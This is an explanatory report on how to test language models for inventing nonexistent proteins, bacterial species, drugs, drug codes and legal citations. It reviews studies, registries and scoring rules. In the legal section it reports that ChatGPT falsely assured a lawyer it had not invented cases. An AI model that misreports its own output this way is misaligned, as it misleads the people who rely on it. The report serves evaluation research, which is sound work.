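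Adding the common name next to the string recovered at least 92% of the lost accuracy. The researchers also copied part of a model's internal state as it processed the name into the same model as it processed the string. This closed at least 76% of the gap in the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Copying the state for a different drug made the correct answer less likely. The models therefore had the information but couldn't retrieve it when given only the string.

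An appendix repeats the test with UniProt accessions, which contain no clues about a protein's structure. Five models had to give the gene symbol for human proteins. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B was tested on 16,388 proteins and the others on 1,000 each. From the accession alone, all five scored 0.0%. From the protein's full name, four of them scored between 51.8% and 66.7%, and the fifth scored 18.8%. (Those four scored higher when the question included the gene symbol, but then it also contained the answer.)

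The models also had to identify where in the cell each protein is found. The best score when given an accession was 23.9%, by ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, which is lower than the 27.3% that answering "cytoplasm" every time would have scored.

These results don't show whether the models treated the accessions as real, because Saadi and Wang counted refusals as failures. A model could score zero by inventing symbols, admitting ignorance or denying that the entry exists. The largest model in the protein test had only 14 billion parameters, and bigger commercial models may recognize more accessions.

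A registry test has to record the kind of failure. If a model fails on the code P12544, the tester can ask about the protein by name, granzyme A, in a new conversation. If the model describes granzyme A correctly, the earlier failure was in linking the code to the protein.

Models like these five would probably show selectivity close to zero on accession codes, as with the gaps in the Hipparcos numbers, even if they knew a lot about proteins. A test should therefore include names and symbols as well as codes, with real items of each type for comparison.

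A question should not include both an accession and a gene or protein name, though. When Saadi and Wang paired an accession with the wrong gene symbol, four of the five models answered with that symbol 85% to 99% of the time. They had told the models to reply with only a symbol, which left little room to object. Even so, a question that combined an unissued accession with a real protein's name would mostly test whether the model knew the name.

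### Real names in wrong answers

Researchers can also use a registry to check names that a model writes itself. *PathGround*, by Ye (2026), shows the limits of this approach. Biologists often start with a list of genes that are unusually active in a sample and want to know which pathways they belong to. A pathway is a set of genes or proteins that work together, and the databases KEGG and Reactome list each pathway's members.

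Ye gave GPT-4.1 229 lists of genes and asked for three to five pathways for each. A program first checked whether each pathway was in KEGG or Reactome, and then whether enough of the listed genes belonged to it. If G is the list and P is the pathway's members, the genes support the answer when

|G ∩ P| ≥ 3, and either p ≤ 0.05 or |G ∩ P| / |G| ≥ 0.08,

where p is the probability that a random list of the same length would overlap with the pathway at least as much.

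| Source of the pathway names | Real pathway | Supported by the genes |
|---|---|---|
| Titles drawn at random from the databases | 100% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 70.8% |
| Standard statistical test with access to the databases | 100% | 97.9% |

About a quarter of GPT-4.1's answers were real pathways that the genes didn't support. One list contained 15 genes from a pathway involved in producing energy and a few connected with interferon, a protein that helps fight viruses. GPT-4.1 included "Interferon Signaling", a real Reactome pathway, but only two of the listed genes belong to it.

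The level of support depends on how many shared genes the rule requires. Requiring only two would let the interferon answer pass and raise GPT-4.1's overall support to 84.6%, while requiring five would lower it to 49.9%. Similarly, the existence figure drops from 96.7% to 83.1% if a name must match a database title exactly, since some of the mismatches are paraphrases of real titles. Because a code either matches or doesn't, this problem doesn't arise when checking codes.

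GPT-4.1 described 93.8% of its unsupported pathways in cautious terms, compared with 91.2% of the supported ones, so readers couldn't use its wording to identify the unsupported pathways. Ye tested only one language model, on artificial gene lists, so the 70.8% figure may not apply to other models or to real experiments. The result for random titles is more general, because any source that copies names from the databases will pass the existence check.

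An existence check can't confirm that a real accession is the right one. If a model gives P12345 as the accession for granzyme A, the answer passes the check, but that accession belongs to rabbit aspartate aminotransferase. Many random strings in UniProt's six-character format would also pass because UniProt has already assigned so many of them, while almost all random strings in its ten-character format would fail. A tester therefore has to open the record and confirm that it describes the right protein.

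## The register of bacterial names

The name of a bacterium, unlike a protein accession, usually contains clues about the organism, mainly in its first word, the genus (a group of related species). In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested 57 language models with 200 invented names, including *Mycobacterium ferrum*. A model with no information about *Mycobacterium ferrum* can still guess from the genus that it resembles *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which causes tuberculosis.

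The main registry for checking bacterial names is the List of Prokaryotic Names with Standing in Nomenclature (LPSN), run by a German microbial culture collection. Prokaryotes are bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

### How a name becomes valid

Oren (2024) explains the procedure in *On validly published names, correct names, and changes in the nomenclature*. Researchers who discover a species can publish its name in the *International Journal of Systematic and Evolutionary Microbiology*, or publish it elsewhere and ask the journal to include it in a Validation List, which appears every two months. Either way, they must choose a type strain, a living culture that fixes what the name refers to, and deposit it in public collections in at least two countries.

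The current rules are in the *International Code of Nomenclature of Prokaryotes. Prokaryotic Code (2025 Revision)*, edited by Oren, Arahal and colleagues (2026). Names must have a Latin form. A name that has not gone through this procedure has "no status under the Rules". On January 1, 1980, bacteriologists kept about 2,500 of the tens of thousands of older names and dropped the rest. According to LPSN, nobody could tell exactly which bacteria the dropped names referred to.

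A name becomes valid only through the journal, so the list of valid names is closed, like the list of HD numbers. LPSN is a copy of that list. Oren recommends it but stresses that the journal is the only official source, and very recent names may be missing from LPSN, according to its *FAQ*. On March 10, 2026, LPSN had 27,442 valid species names.

Biologists also use many names that are not valid. In *TYGS and LPSN in 2025*, Freese, Meier-Kolthoff and colleagues (2025) report that LPSN contained more than 59,000 names of species and larger groups, of which just over 34,000 were valid under the Code. Some of the others belong to organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory. These names begin with *Candidatus* and have had a parallel official status since the latest revision. Others are names that researchers published but never had validated. Every month, LPSN's staff urge such researchers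 to seek validation.

LPSN puts quotation marks around names that are not valid. Parte (2020) gives "Chlamydia caviae" as an example. This bacterium is real and infects guinea pigs, so a tester who searched only the valid names in 2020 would have mistaken it for an invented one.

A species can also have several valid names. In 2016 researchers moved *Clostridium difficile*, a common cause of hospital infections, to a new genus and renamed it *Clostridioides difficile*. Unlike HGNC, the Code allows biologists to use either name, depending on which genus they think the species belongs to. LPSN selects one as the "correct name" and lists the other as a synonym, but a model may use either.

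### The invented names

Münch and colleagues made 50 names of each of four kinds:

| Kind of name | Example | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Two English words | "Amber Field" | It isn't Latin |
| Two Latin-looking words | *Solispira lumina* | The genus doesn't exist |
| Real genus, invented species word | *Mycobacterium ferrum* | The genus has no such species |
| Invented genus, real species word | *Temporibacter coli* | The genus doesn't exist |

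A model can reject the English pairs by their form alone, as it can malformed codes. The third kind is the hardest to reject by form, because rejecting it requires knowledge of the species in a real genus.

Münch, Safaei and colleagues state on their project page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, that the names are absent from LPSN, two other named sources and "every other recognised database". The page gives no date for this check. A dated check would take little effort, because LPSN lets anyone download its list of valid species names or search it with a program.

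An invented name could have become real since then, although this is unlikely. The number of valid species names passed 20,000 in August 2020, according to LPSN, so it has grown by roughly 1,300 a year. But far more two-word names are possible, and nobody can register one without a culture of a new species. Invented names that use a real genus are the most likely to become real, because biologists regularly add species to existing genera.

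A bigger problem is that a name may belong to something other than a bacterium. "Silver Pine", one of the English pairs, is the common name of a New Zealand tree. The main prompt told models to reject a name that was not "a real or recognized species". Its examples were all bacteria, but it did not specify bacteria, so a model that rated its knowledge of the tree would have been marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

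### How often models accepted them

The models had to rate the amount of information available about each species as "limited", "moderate" or "extensive", or answer "NA" if the species was not real or they had no information. Münch and colleagues counted every answer except "NA" as a hallucination, which corresponds to a false acceptance in this report.

Of 11,399 replies, 33.6% were false acceptances, 66.0% were "NA", and the rest were technical failures. The models, released between 2023 and 2025, had false acceptance rates from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, had the lowest rate, accepting one name out of 200, and Llama 3.2 3B had the highest. GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" for 195 names and Grok 4 for 192. The difference of four names between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 is too small to show which would do better on a new set of names.

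Many of the false acceptances were mild. A model that chooses "limited" for *Solispira lumina* treats it as a real species but doesn't claim to know much about it. If only "moderate" and "extensive" count as errors, the range of error rates shrinks to between 0% and about 65%.

The project page also scores each reply from 0 for "extensive" to 3 for "NA". A model that answered "limited" every time would average 2 out of 3 despite accepting every invented name. The score also excludes real species, so a model could get the top score by answering "NA" to everything.

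The overall rates limit how well or badly a model could have done on each kind of name. Llama 3.2 3B rejected only 16 of all the names, so it must have accepted at least 34 of the 50 English pairs. Names like "Amber Field" were therefore not easy for every model. GPT-5-nano made only one error, so it accepted at most 2% of any kind. For models in between, the average can hide a serious weakness. A model that accepted all 50 invented species in real genera and rejected everything else would have a false acceptance rate of 25%, which is better than average. Münch and colleagues therefore chart the four kinds separately for each model.

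### What offering "NA" does

Münch and colleagues compared three prompts on a few models. MicrobeLLM, the software they built for the study, includes the full wording of the prompts. The table gives the percentage of invented names that models misclassified.

| Prompt | Offers "NA" | Llama 3 8B | Larger models such as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief definitions | No | 98% | 1.5% |
| Longer definitions | Yes | 97.5% | 0.5% |
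| Definitions with numbers and examples | Yes | 74% | 0% |

The second prompt offered "NA" as an answer, but Llama 3 8B used it for at most five of the 200 names. The third prompt, which worked better, defined "limited" as, for instance, fewer than 10 scientific articles and fewer than five strains, and gave real but obscure species as examples. These details may have given the model something to compare an unfamiliar name with. But the two prompts differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

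The 1.5% in the first row is puzzling because that prompt offered no way to reject a name. Either the larger models ignored the three permitted answers almost every time, or the scoring treated "limited" as acceptable for this prompt. The first row is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the effect of "NA".

The "NA" instruction also gives models a hint that some names may not be real, so they may accept more invented names in ordinary use than the 33.6% figure would indicate. All 57 models received the third prompt, which was the most effective of the three for Llama 3 8B.

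"NA" can mean either that the species does not exist or that the model does not know, so the 66.0% is a rate of abstention, not of correct denial. Offering "no such species" and "I don't know" as separate options would distinguish the two.

### The same models on real species

The researchers gave the third prompt to 22 models for 3,884 real species. GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" for about twice as many of these species as the other models did. GPT-5-nano's excellent result on invented names may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to answer "NA".

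Selectivity would show how much of the result comes from caution, but it requires the share of real species that each model accepted. The false acceptance rate alone gives only an upper limit:

selectivity ≤ 100 − false acceptance rate.

Llama 3.2 3B's selectivity can be at most 100 − 92 = 8 points, so it could barely distinguish real species from invented ones, however well it did on the real ones. For Llama 3 8B, the limit is 26 points. GPT-5-nano's limit of 99.5 points leaves a much wider range of possible values. Its selectivity would be 98 − 0.5 = 97.5 points if it answered "NA" for 2% of real species, but only 39.5 points if it did so for 60%. Either rate could be "twice as many" as other models.

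The false rejection rate is even harder to calculate. When a model answers "NA" for a real species, it may be rejecting the name as nonexistent or indicating that it lacks information about the species, because the prompt specifies "NA" for both cases.

The real species used for comparison also vary widely in how well known they are. Münch and colleagues chose them because databases already record many of their traits, which favors well-studied species. *Escherichia coli* had 118 million Google results. *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*, which had four, is a much fairer match for *Solispira lumina*. The researchers also had a list of 15,256 species with sparser records, but tested only one model, Grok 3 mini, on it.

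The models disagreed widely about the real species, all giving the same rating for only 91. GPT-4o-mini rated the information on 1,391 species as "extensive", compared with 111 for GPT-4, although the prompt defined the term as more than 50 articles and more than 10 strains. The models evidently apply the scale differently, and some may also have a lower threshold for choosing "limited" over "NA".

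Renaming caused some of the disagreement. *Metamycoplasma arthritidis*, one of the species the models disagreed on most, belonged to the genus *Mycoplasma* until a reclassification in 2018. A model's training data may include a lot about it under the old name and little under the new one. Species that have never been renamed make better comparison items, and LPSN's records of synonyms can help a tester find them.

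### Rating knowledge and describing an organism

A model that answers "NA" when asked to rate its knowledge might still invent details when asked for a description. GPT-4o accepted about nine in ten invented bacteria when HalluLens asked for information about them, but Münch and colleagues describe its tendency to hallucinate on their rating task as only moderate. The different tasks could explain much of this gap. The type of question also mattered in PhantomBench, where most models failed more often on questions about meaning than on questions about existence. The names could explain some of the gap too, because HalluLens had no equivalent of "Amber Field".

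Münch and colleagues asked models to describe only real bacteria. For each species, a model had to choose from fixed options for traits such as cell shape, ability to move and the level of laboratory safety required. Models were somewhat more accurate on species they said they knew better. Average accuracy, adjusted so that common and rare answers counted equally, was 72.6% where models rated their knowledge "limited", 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive". The difference is only about seven points, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that the description is right.

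Even a correct description is weak evidence that a model has learned about a species, because the model can often infer traits from the genus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned *Brucella cytisi*, which needs only the lowest level of laboratory safety, to the level for dangerous pathogens. The researchers think it made this error because the species has harmful relatives. The same kind of inference would produce a believable description of *Mycobacterium ferrum*, since most species of *Mycobacterium* are rod-shaped and cannot move.

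Some later MicrobeLLM prompts address this by asking how much a model knows about a single trait of a species. They tell the model to answer "NA" if it can't separate that knowledge from a general assumption about related organisms.

The trait questions could also be put to the 200 invented names if "no such species" and "I don't know" were added as options. The original questions required a choice for every trait and didn't allow "NA", so even a model that recognized a name as invented would have had to give it a cell shape. With the added options, the results would show how often a model describes a bacterium that it had rejected when rating its knowledge.

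## Drug names and drug codes

Like the name of a bacterium, a drug name often contains a clue about what it refers to, but the clue usually comes at the end. Names ending in "-cillin" belong to penicillins, and names ending in "-olol" belong to beta blockers, which slow the heart. No drug is called "dimicillin", but a model can describe it as an antibiotic from the ending alone. Some drug codes indicate the type of drug and others are arbitrary numbers, so a tester can choose how much of a clue to give the model.

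### Four lists of drugs

Four systems cover most of the names and codes a tester would want. The World Health Organization (WHO) selects an International Nonproprietary Name (INN) for each new active ingredient, and a WHO center in Oslo maintains the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which sorts drugs by use. In the United States, the National Library of Medicine runs RxNorm, which assigns numbers to ingredients and products, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the National Drug Code (NDC), which identifies individual packages. The antibiotic amoxicillin appears in all four.

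| System | Amoxicillin's entry | What a missing entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| INN | amoxicillin | WHO has not given any ingredient this name |
| ATC | J01CA04 | The current classification has no such code |
| RxNorm | 723 | Depends on the status that RxNorm returns |
| NDC | A separate code for each package | No company currently lists such a package in the US |

A drug name can be real without being on the INN list. WHO doesn't issue INNs for mixtures or for long-established drugs such as morphine, and the United States sometimes uses a different name, such as acetaminophen for paracetamol. The list also excludes brand names. If "dimicillin" is missing from the list, no ingredient has that INN, but a tester should still check that no company sells a product called Dimicillin.

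An ATC code describes the drug in steps. In J01CA04, J stands for drugs against infections, J01 for antibacterials, J01C for penicillins and J01CA for penicillins that work against a broad range of bacteria. The last two digits identify amoxicillin. A drug with several uses can have several codes, as aspirin does. The Oslo center adds drugs only on request, so a drug without an ATC code may be real. An unissued code such as J01CA77 still indicates a penicillin.

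RxNorm is the most convenient of the four for a test, because its query interface distinguishes between different kinds of missing entry.

| Status of an RxNorm number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Active | The entry is in the current release |
| Remapped | Another entry has replaced it |
| Quantified | More precise entries, which state a quantity, have replaced it |
| Obsolete | RxNorm has retired it |
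| NotCurrent | An earlier release contained it, but only as a term from another vocabulary |
| Unknown | RxNorm has no record of the number |

Only the last of these supplies a clearly nonexistent item.

An NDC has three segments. The FDA assigns the first to a company, and the company chooses the second for the product and the third for the package. The code has ten digits in one of three layouts, and billing systems add a zero to make eleven. If somebody leaves out the hyphens, the same ten digits can stand for three different codes:

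| Layout | How 1234567890 divides | Eleven-digit form |
|---|---|---|
| 4-4-2 | 1234-5678-90 | 01234-5678-90 |
| 5-3-2 | 12345-678-90 | 12345-0678-90 |
| 5-4-1 | 12345-6789-0 | 12345-6789-00 |

A tester who looked up only one of these could wrongly conclude that the code didn't exist. The FDA proposed a single 12-digit layout (6-4-2) in 2022 because it was running out of company codes, so a test should store each code with its hyphens. The FDA's public directory also drops discontinued products, so a code missing from today's directory may still have been used in the past. Older rules let companies reuse a discontinued code for a different drug after five years.

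A drug missing from US lists may still exist. Gliclazide, a diabetes drug common in Europe and Asia, has an INN and an ATC code, but no company sells it as a finished medicine in the United States. Foreign brand names may also be missing. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and two other models read Indian prescriptions. Most of the medication details the models made up were wrong generic names, which they had to infer because the prescriptions didn't give them. A tester with only US lists couldn't check these answers or tell an unfamiliar Indian brand from an invented one.

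### Real endings on invented names

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to these endings. They started from the American Medical Association's list of word parts that signal drug classes in US drug names. For each of 653 word parts, they took a real drug name, such as ampicillin, and replaced the rest of the name, which they call the stem, to make an invented name with a real ending, such as dimicillin. They then replaced the ending too, which produced a wholly invented word, such as dimiglimto.

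The researchers searched Google for each invented name, such as dimicillin, and found none listed as a medication in the first ten results. Searching training text would have been a worse check, because 37 of the 653 real drugs (5.7%) never appear in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. A tester who relied on that text, as Jung and Gonen relied on Dolma, would have classed those 37 drugs as nonexistent.

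The ten models were two Gemini Flash models, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and six smaller ones, three of them medical. In a multiple-choice task, each model had to identify a drug by choosing between the definition that matched the ending of its name, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the other task, each model answered an open question in the form "Is dimicillin effective and appropriate for treating bacterial infections?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the reply treated the drug as real, and agreed with people on 92.3% of 300 replies.

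On both tasks, a real ending made models more likely to accept an invented name. In the multiple-choice task, this effect was stronger in Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models than in the 7-billion-parameter models. Larger models have presumably learned the endings better, which helps them with real drugs but misleads them about invented ones. Models even tended to accept names such as "tablecillin", which add a real ending to an everyday word. Asking models to reason before answering made them accept fewer invented drugs, but also reject slightly more real ones.

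### Medical models

The extra medical training that turned Qwen2.5 7B into Meditron3 7B made the model much worse at telling real drugs from invented ones in the open questions. The overall rates below combine Mo and colleagues' results for different categories of drug.

| Model | Real drugs treated as real | Invented drugs with real endings treated as real | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 36% | 38 points |
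| Meditron3 7B | 86% | 71% | 15 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55% | 39% | 16 points |

The extra training raised acceptance of real drugs by 12 points and of invented ones by 35. HuatuoGPT-o1, another medical version of Qwen2.5, also tended to treat real drugs, invented drugs and meaningless words alike. OLMo had almost the same selectivity as Meditron3 for a different reason, since it failed to treat nearly half the real drugs as real.

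In the multiple-choice task, Meditron3 chose the matching definition for 63% of the real drugs and 33% of the invented ones, compared with 54% and 25% for Qwen2.5. The gap is about 30 points for both models, so medical training doesn't seem to have removed Meditron3's ability to tell the names apart. The model showed that ability when "non-existent drug" was one of the options, but much less when the prompt didn't mention that possibility.

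### How much of an answer comes from the ending

A model may correctly call ampicillin an antibiotic because it has learned about the drug or only because the name ends in "-cillin". To distinguish these cases, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each real name and recorded the probability p that the model assigned to the matching definition. For open questions, they used the probability of "Yes".

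| Version | Stem | Ending | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Real | Real | ampicillin |
| NR | Invented | Real | dimicillin |
| RN | Real | Invented | ampiglimto |
| NN | Invented | Invented | dimiglimto |

The part of the response that comes from the ending is

ending score = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN).

The numerator is the effect of adding only the real ending to a meaningless word, and the denominator is the effect of using the whole real name. The stem score is the same fraction with RN in place of NR. The remainder is the whole-name score, which reflects what the model recognizes only when both parts are present:

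whole-name score = (p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN).

As a made-up example, suppose the four probabilities are 0.90 for ampicillin, 0.70 for dimicillin, 0.20 for ampiglimto and 0.10 for dimiglimto. The denominator is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The ending score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, and the stem and whole-name scores are each 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. Three quarters of the model's response to "ampicillin" would come from "-cillin". The researchers calculated each score with ten sets of invented parts and averaged the results.

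The three scores add up to 1, but one can exceed 1 if another is negative, so they aren't true shares. For the real drug antazoline, OLMo's ending score on the open question was 2.27 and its whole-name score was −1.52. The model was more inclined to accept an invented name ending in "-azoline" as real than to accept antazoline.

The ending of the name was the dominant source for 18% of the drugs in OLMo's multiple-choice answers and 12% in its open ones, compared with 32% and 17% for Qwen2.5. Many other drugs had "no signal", meaning the model didn't reliably distinguish the real name from a meaningless word. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that this group made up 51% to 59% of the drugs for OLMo and that the model showed no real sign of knowing them.

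That reading is plausible for OLMo but wouldn't fit every model. Meditron3 had no signal for 73% of the drugs on the open questions, yet it treated 83% of those drugs as real. It assigned a high probability to "Yes" for almost any word, so there was little difference to measure. It may still have contained a good deal of information about some of the drugs.

Ai2 also says that OLMo relied more on a drug name's ending when the drug was rarer in its training data. The evidence comes only from the multiple-choice task, where a drug's frequency correlated weakly with its ending score (−0.21). On the open questions, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

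An experiment on OLMo's internal state suggests that a fairly simple signal controls these decisions. Mo and colleagues trained a single pattern to separate the invented names that OLMo accepted from the ones it rejected. Subtracting the pattern changed 84% of the firmest acceptances to "non-existent drug", and adding it changed 76% of the firmest rejections to the matching definition. All the names were invented, so the pattern tracks the model's decision rather than whether a drug exists.

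### Invented terms in patient cases

People often mention a drug or disease without asking about it. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues put one made-up disease, symptom or test into each fictional patient case. Models often explained the made-up term in confident detail. According to Medical Economics (2025), the experiment used 300 cases and six models, and the failure rate reached 83%.

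The researchers then added one line to the prompt warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said this cut errors "nearly in half". In the averages that Omar and colleagues published, errors fell by only a third, from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, improved from 53% to 23%.

Every case contained a made-up term, so the experiment can't show whether the warning also made models doubt real diseases and tests. Invented terms like these need to stay off the web, where models may pick them up. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that this happened with "bixonimania".

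*Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used Pokémon names, which already appear widely on the web. According to Mo and colleagues, models mistook these names for real drugs when they appeared in medication lists. Most models' training data probably includes a great deal about Pokémon, so a lack of information about the names is unlikely to explain the mistake. The models may have treated every name as a drug because it was on a medication list.

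### When inferring a class is an error

Calling dimicillin a penicillin has some basis. WHO reserves certain endings for certain drug classes, so an unfamiliar name that ends in "-cillin" probably belongs to a penicillin or is a misspelling of one. The inference is useful when a drug is too new or rare for a model to have learned about it. It can also protect people with a penicillin allergy, who should be wary of any drug with that ending until a pharmacist has checked it. Ai2 also says that relying on the ending is not necessarily a problem in itself.

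But the ending indicates only what class a drug with that name would belong to. It doesn't show that the drug exists, that it works for a particular infection or that 500 milligrams is a safe dose. Models often supply such details anyway. Mo and colleagues examined 70 replies that treated an invented drug as real. In 31%, every claim could be traced to a real drug. Another 47% mixed traceable claims with fabricated ones, and 21% contained no traceable claims. The model had often mistaken the invented name for another name of a real drug.

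The same thing happens with real drugs. OLMo described seliciclib as a breast cancer drug and gave it targets and trial results that belong to other "-ciclib" drugs. It got the broad class right, since all "-ciclib" drugs block enzymes that control cell division, but the details were wrong. It got even the class wrong for antazoline, an antihistamine that it described as a drug that narrows blood vessels. The ending "-azoline" covers both kinds of drug, and OLMo apparently confused antazoline with naphazoline.

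Models rarely tell the user that they are inferring. When Gemini 3 Flash treated an invented drug as real in the open questions, it expressed uncertainty 1.8% of the time. OLMo did so 27% of the time and Meditron3 34%, but both hedged at least as often about real drugs, so their hedging wouldn't help a reader spot the invented ones.

Asking for an explanation helps with some models. Mo and colleagues asked three models to explain their multiple-choice answers for 70 invented drug names with real endings. OLMo chose the definition that matched the ending for 26 names and mentioned the ending in 12 of those answers. Qwen2.5 mentioned it in 8 of its 41 matching answers, and Meditron3 in 2 of 42.

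The study's scoring can't distinguish a careful inference from a false claim. The multiple-choice task called for only letters as answers. For the open questions, the judge had to answer "Yes" if a reply discussed the name in a medical context at all, so "I can't find a drug called dimicillin, but the ending suggests a penicillin" could count as treating the drug as real, even though it is probably the most helpful reply.

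Under a better rule, the judge would check whether the reply presents the drug as real and whether it says anything about the drug that doesn't follow from the published meaning of the name's ending. The replies below are invented.

| Reply | Presents the drug as real | Goes beyond the ending | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no drug called dimicillin. The ending would suggest a penicillin." | No | No | Correct denial, sound inference |
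| "I don't know this drug. If it exists, the ending suggests a penicillin." | No | No | Abstention, sound inference |
| "Dimicillin is a penicillin." | Yes | No | False acceptance, class only |
| "Dimicillin is a penicillin that treats ear infections in children." | Yes | Yes | False acceptance, invented details |
| "I can't confirm this drug, but the usual dose is 500 mg." | No | Yes | False acceptance, invented details |

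The last reply fails despite its warning, for the same reason that a made-up star magnitude fails even with a warning. The third reply is less harmful than the fourth, but it still tells the user that the drug exists. If a test reports the two kinds of false acceptance separately, readers can decide how much weight to give each.

The judge needs WHO's definitions of the endings to apply this rule. For example, a reply that says an invented "-azoline" drug must be an antihistamine claims more than the ending shows, because the drug could equally be one that narrows blood vessels. The same rule should apply to real drugs. A model that says only "the ending suggests a penicillin" about ampicillin counts as abstaining, so it can't raise its selectivity by giving that reply every time.

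### Testing codes instead of names

No published study seems to have tested models by asking them about nonexistent drug codes. Born and colleagues came closest, but they examined SNOMED CT codes that the models wrote themselves.

Such a test could show how much a clue in the code leads a model to invent a drug, as comparing dimicillin with dimiglimto does for names. An unissued ATC code such as J01CA77 indicates a penicillin, while an unissued RxNorm number indicates nothing about the drug. If a model invented drugs much more often for the ATC code, the code's built-in meaning would be the likely reason. An NDC falls in between because its first segment identifies the company. If a tester combined a real company's segment with a product segment that the company has never used, a model might name the company correctly but invent the medicine.

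Each kind of code would need real examples for comparison, including codes for rarely used drugs. As with protein accessions, the tester should also ask about the same drugs by name, using both brand and generic names, because swapping one for the other slightly lowers models' scores on medical exam questions.

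## Legal citation indexes

A US legal citation combines a case name with a code that locates the opinion. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of automatic citation checking, uses the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The name identifies the two sides. The opinion begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series. A reporter is a series of books that prints court opinions. The number 767, called a pincite, points to a particular page within the opinion, and the parentheses contain the court and the year.

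The reporter named in a case citation also reveals the level of court. As Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Legal Fictions*, the US Reports contain only Supreme Court cases, the Federal Reporter covers appeals courts, and the Federal Supplement covers trial courts. All four models they tested could name the court for nearly every Supreme Court case, which takes no knowledge of the case itself. When asked who wrote the majority opinion, GPT-4 was wrong for 80% of Supreme Court cases and 95% of appeals cases. The judge's name is therefore a better property to ask about than the court.

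A printed reporter volume doesn't change, so the list of pages on which its cases begin is fixed. Case law as a whole has no such list, because many decisions never appear in a reporter and the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, give cases their own numbers, such as 2006 WL 644442.

### Pages where no case begins

A false citation can point to three different things. The examples come from Liu and colleagues.

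| Where the citation leads | Example | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| To no page | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | Nothing, because no reporter has this name |
| To another case | *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348 | *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* |
| Into the middle of an opinion | 130 S. Ct. 608 | Part of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, which begins on page 599 |

The researchers made up the first citation, and a ChatGPT model wrote the second. The third comes from a real brief, whose writer correctly used page 608 as a pincite. The citation becomes false only if someone presents 608 as the first page of a case.

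Pages in the middle of an opinion make the best test items. *Mohawk* fills page 608 and continues on page 609, so no other case can begin on page 608. A tester can prove this from the opinion alone, without a complete index of American cases, but needs a copy that shows the printed page numbers, which free copies often lack.

The best reply to a question about "the case that begins at 130 S. Ct. 608" is that no case begins there. A reply that identifies the page as part of *Mohawk* also deserves credit, but one that supplies a different case is a fabrication.

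Proving that a case name is unused is much harder. Millions of people and companies have gone to court, and an invented pair of names may match a real dispute in a county courthouse. A tester who includes a name should treat the name and the address together as the test item. "*Harmon v. Tidewater Freight*, 130 S. Ct. 608" is false whether or not a Harmon ever sued a Tidewater Freight, because that page is part of *Mohawk*.

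### How CourtListener looks up a citation

In the best-known incident, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Lissner reports in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* that the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether it had made things up, and it replied that it hadn't. The court sanctioned the lawyer. Opposing lawyers and the judge's staff also have to spend time searching for cases that don't exist. Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

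Lissner was announcing a free checking service from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, a public database of US court opinions. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes the service. A user sends either a single citation or a block of text of up to 64,000 characters, about 50 pages. A program called Eyecite finds the citations in the text, splits each one into volume, reporter and page, and puts it into standard form, changing "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644". Eyecite's developers analyzed more than 50 million citations to collect the abbreviations that American courts have used for reporters. The service then searches the database for each citation and returns one of five replies.

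| Reply | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One case matches | 576 U.S. 644, *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| 300 | More than one case matches | 1 H. 150, because "H." can stand for three reporters and two of them have a case there |
| 400 | The service doesn't recognize the reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | The reporter is real, but nothing in the database matches | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | The request contained more than 250 citations, and the service didn't look this one up | The 251st citation in a long brief |

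A status code other than 200 doesn't always mean that a case doesn't exist. A 300 means that at least two cases exist, and a 429 doesn't indicate whether the case exists. A 400 means that the citation is malformed, which makes it a weak test item.

The most important reply is a 404, which can mean that the volume has no such page, that the page falls in the middle of an opinion, or that the database lacks the case. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 look up 130 S. Ct. 608, the service returned a 404, although the page exists and the database lists *Mohawk* under 130 S. Ct. 599.

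Even a 200 response doesn't confirm that a citation is right, because the service matches the volume, reporter and page but not the case name. The false citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* would lead to *Malcolm*. The reply includes the matching case's details, and the tester has to compare its name with the cited one.

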